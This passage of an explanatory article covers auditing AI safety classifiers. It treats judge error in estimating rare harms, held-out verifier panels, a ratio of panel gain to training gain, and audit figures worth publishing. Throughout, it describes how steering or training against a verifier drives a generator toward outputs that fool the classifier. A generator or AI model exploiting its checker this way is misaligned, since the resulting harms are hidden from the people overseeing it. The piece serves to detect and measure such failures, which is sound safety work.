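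The method's estimate depends on the accuracy of its judge. If the steering classifier were the judge, h(x) would be 0 for every confident miss, so those misses would add nothing to the estimated risk, however many samples the developer drew. False alarms also distort the estimate. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the estimate for a prompt with a true risk of one in 10,000 comes out about 11 times too high. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges are fallible and that the method requires access to the model's weights. They tested it only on language models, which give an exact probability for each output. Diffusion models don't readily provide one for a finished image.

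### Keeping the auditing verifier out of the system

If a developer also steers with a second verifier that finds some of the misses, that verifier can no longer show how many remain. In the running example with independent errors, steering with it would remove 475 of the 500 misses. But it would pass everything that remains, so it would flag nothing whether 25 misses were left or 2,500. The developer would need a third verifier to find out.

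Steering or training against the auditing verifier drives the generator toward outputs that this verifier overrates, as it did with the first verifier. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, recommends keeping a panel of verifiers that the trained system never optimizes against. At each stage of training, the panel judges the outputs that the training verifier passed, and the developer reports the share that the panel rejects. This extends the held-out scoring used in red-teaming text generators.

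They also propose a single number for how much of an improvement is real:

panel's gain / training verifier's gain

Suppose that during training the average safety score rises by 0.30 according to the training verifier and by 0.06 according to the panel. The ratio is 0.2, meaning the panel's scores show only a fifth of the gain. A negative ratio would mean the panel's score fell while the training score rose. Wan and colleagues advise publishing both gains along with the ratio, which becomes unstable when the training verifier's gain is small. The panel can also share errors with the training verifier, so its scores can register a gain that isn't there.

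Developers can still add the misses an audit finds to the classifier's training data, as long as they measure the result on a fresh sample. Testing on the same misses would show only that the classifier had memorized them. Repeatedly choosing the version of a generator that the panel scores highest is also a weak form of optimization, so some verifiers or reviewers should play no part in that choice either.

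Audit results also go out of date. Wan and colleagues point out that a statistical guarantee from a set of test outputs holds only while later outputs come from the same distribution. Steering and training change that distribution, so a miss rate measured on unsteered outputs, or before the latest round of training, has to be measured again.

### Figures worth publishing

Two rates describe confident misses, and steering affects them very differently. In the next table, a confident miss is a harmful output that the classifier gives a p above 0.99, and guidance is assumed to be ideal.

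| Figure | Without steering | With ideal steering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of all outputs | 10% | 0.55% |
| Share of harmful outputs with a p above 0.99 | 5% | Practically 100% |
| Harmful share of outputs with a p above 0.99 | 0.55% | 0.55% |

The second row, the confident miss rate, jumps to 100% because steering has removed all the other harmful outputs. Read alone, it would make a successful system look like a failure, but a developer who saw only the first row wouldn't know that more steering can't help. The third row tests the steering itself. Ideal guidance leaves this figure unchanged, so a clear rise suggests that the sampler is producing new outputs that fool the classifier. To detect a rise, the developer has to audit samples from both the steered and the unsteered generator.

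Each of these figures should come with a confidence interval, the number of checks behind it and the sampling method. Wan and colleagues want developers of verifiers to publish nine measures, including separate false positive and false negative rates, the agreement between two human annotators, the change in the verifier's error rate over training, and the errors that a deliberate search can find. For best-of-n selection, tail calibration would show whether quality falls among the highest-scoring outputs.

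Online platforms already measure some of this routinely. Pinterest has run its audits daily for more than a year and alerts staff when the harmful share shifts by more than a set amount from week to week. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between this share and confirmed user reports, which suggests that reports alone would have been a poor guide. Meta has released software for the same kind of weighted sampling. The Pinterest researchers say that regulators increasingly expect measurements of what users actually see because of transparency rules such as the European Union's Digital Services Act. But Pinterest keeps the absolute size of the harmful share confidential for sensitive policies.

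The AI Security Institute, a British government body, supported Angell and colleagues' work on rare harms from AI models with a grant. Their method measures how often a model produces harmful outputs. To measure confident misses, a developer would also have to record the safety classifier's score for each harmful output the judge finds.
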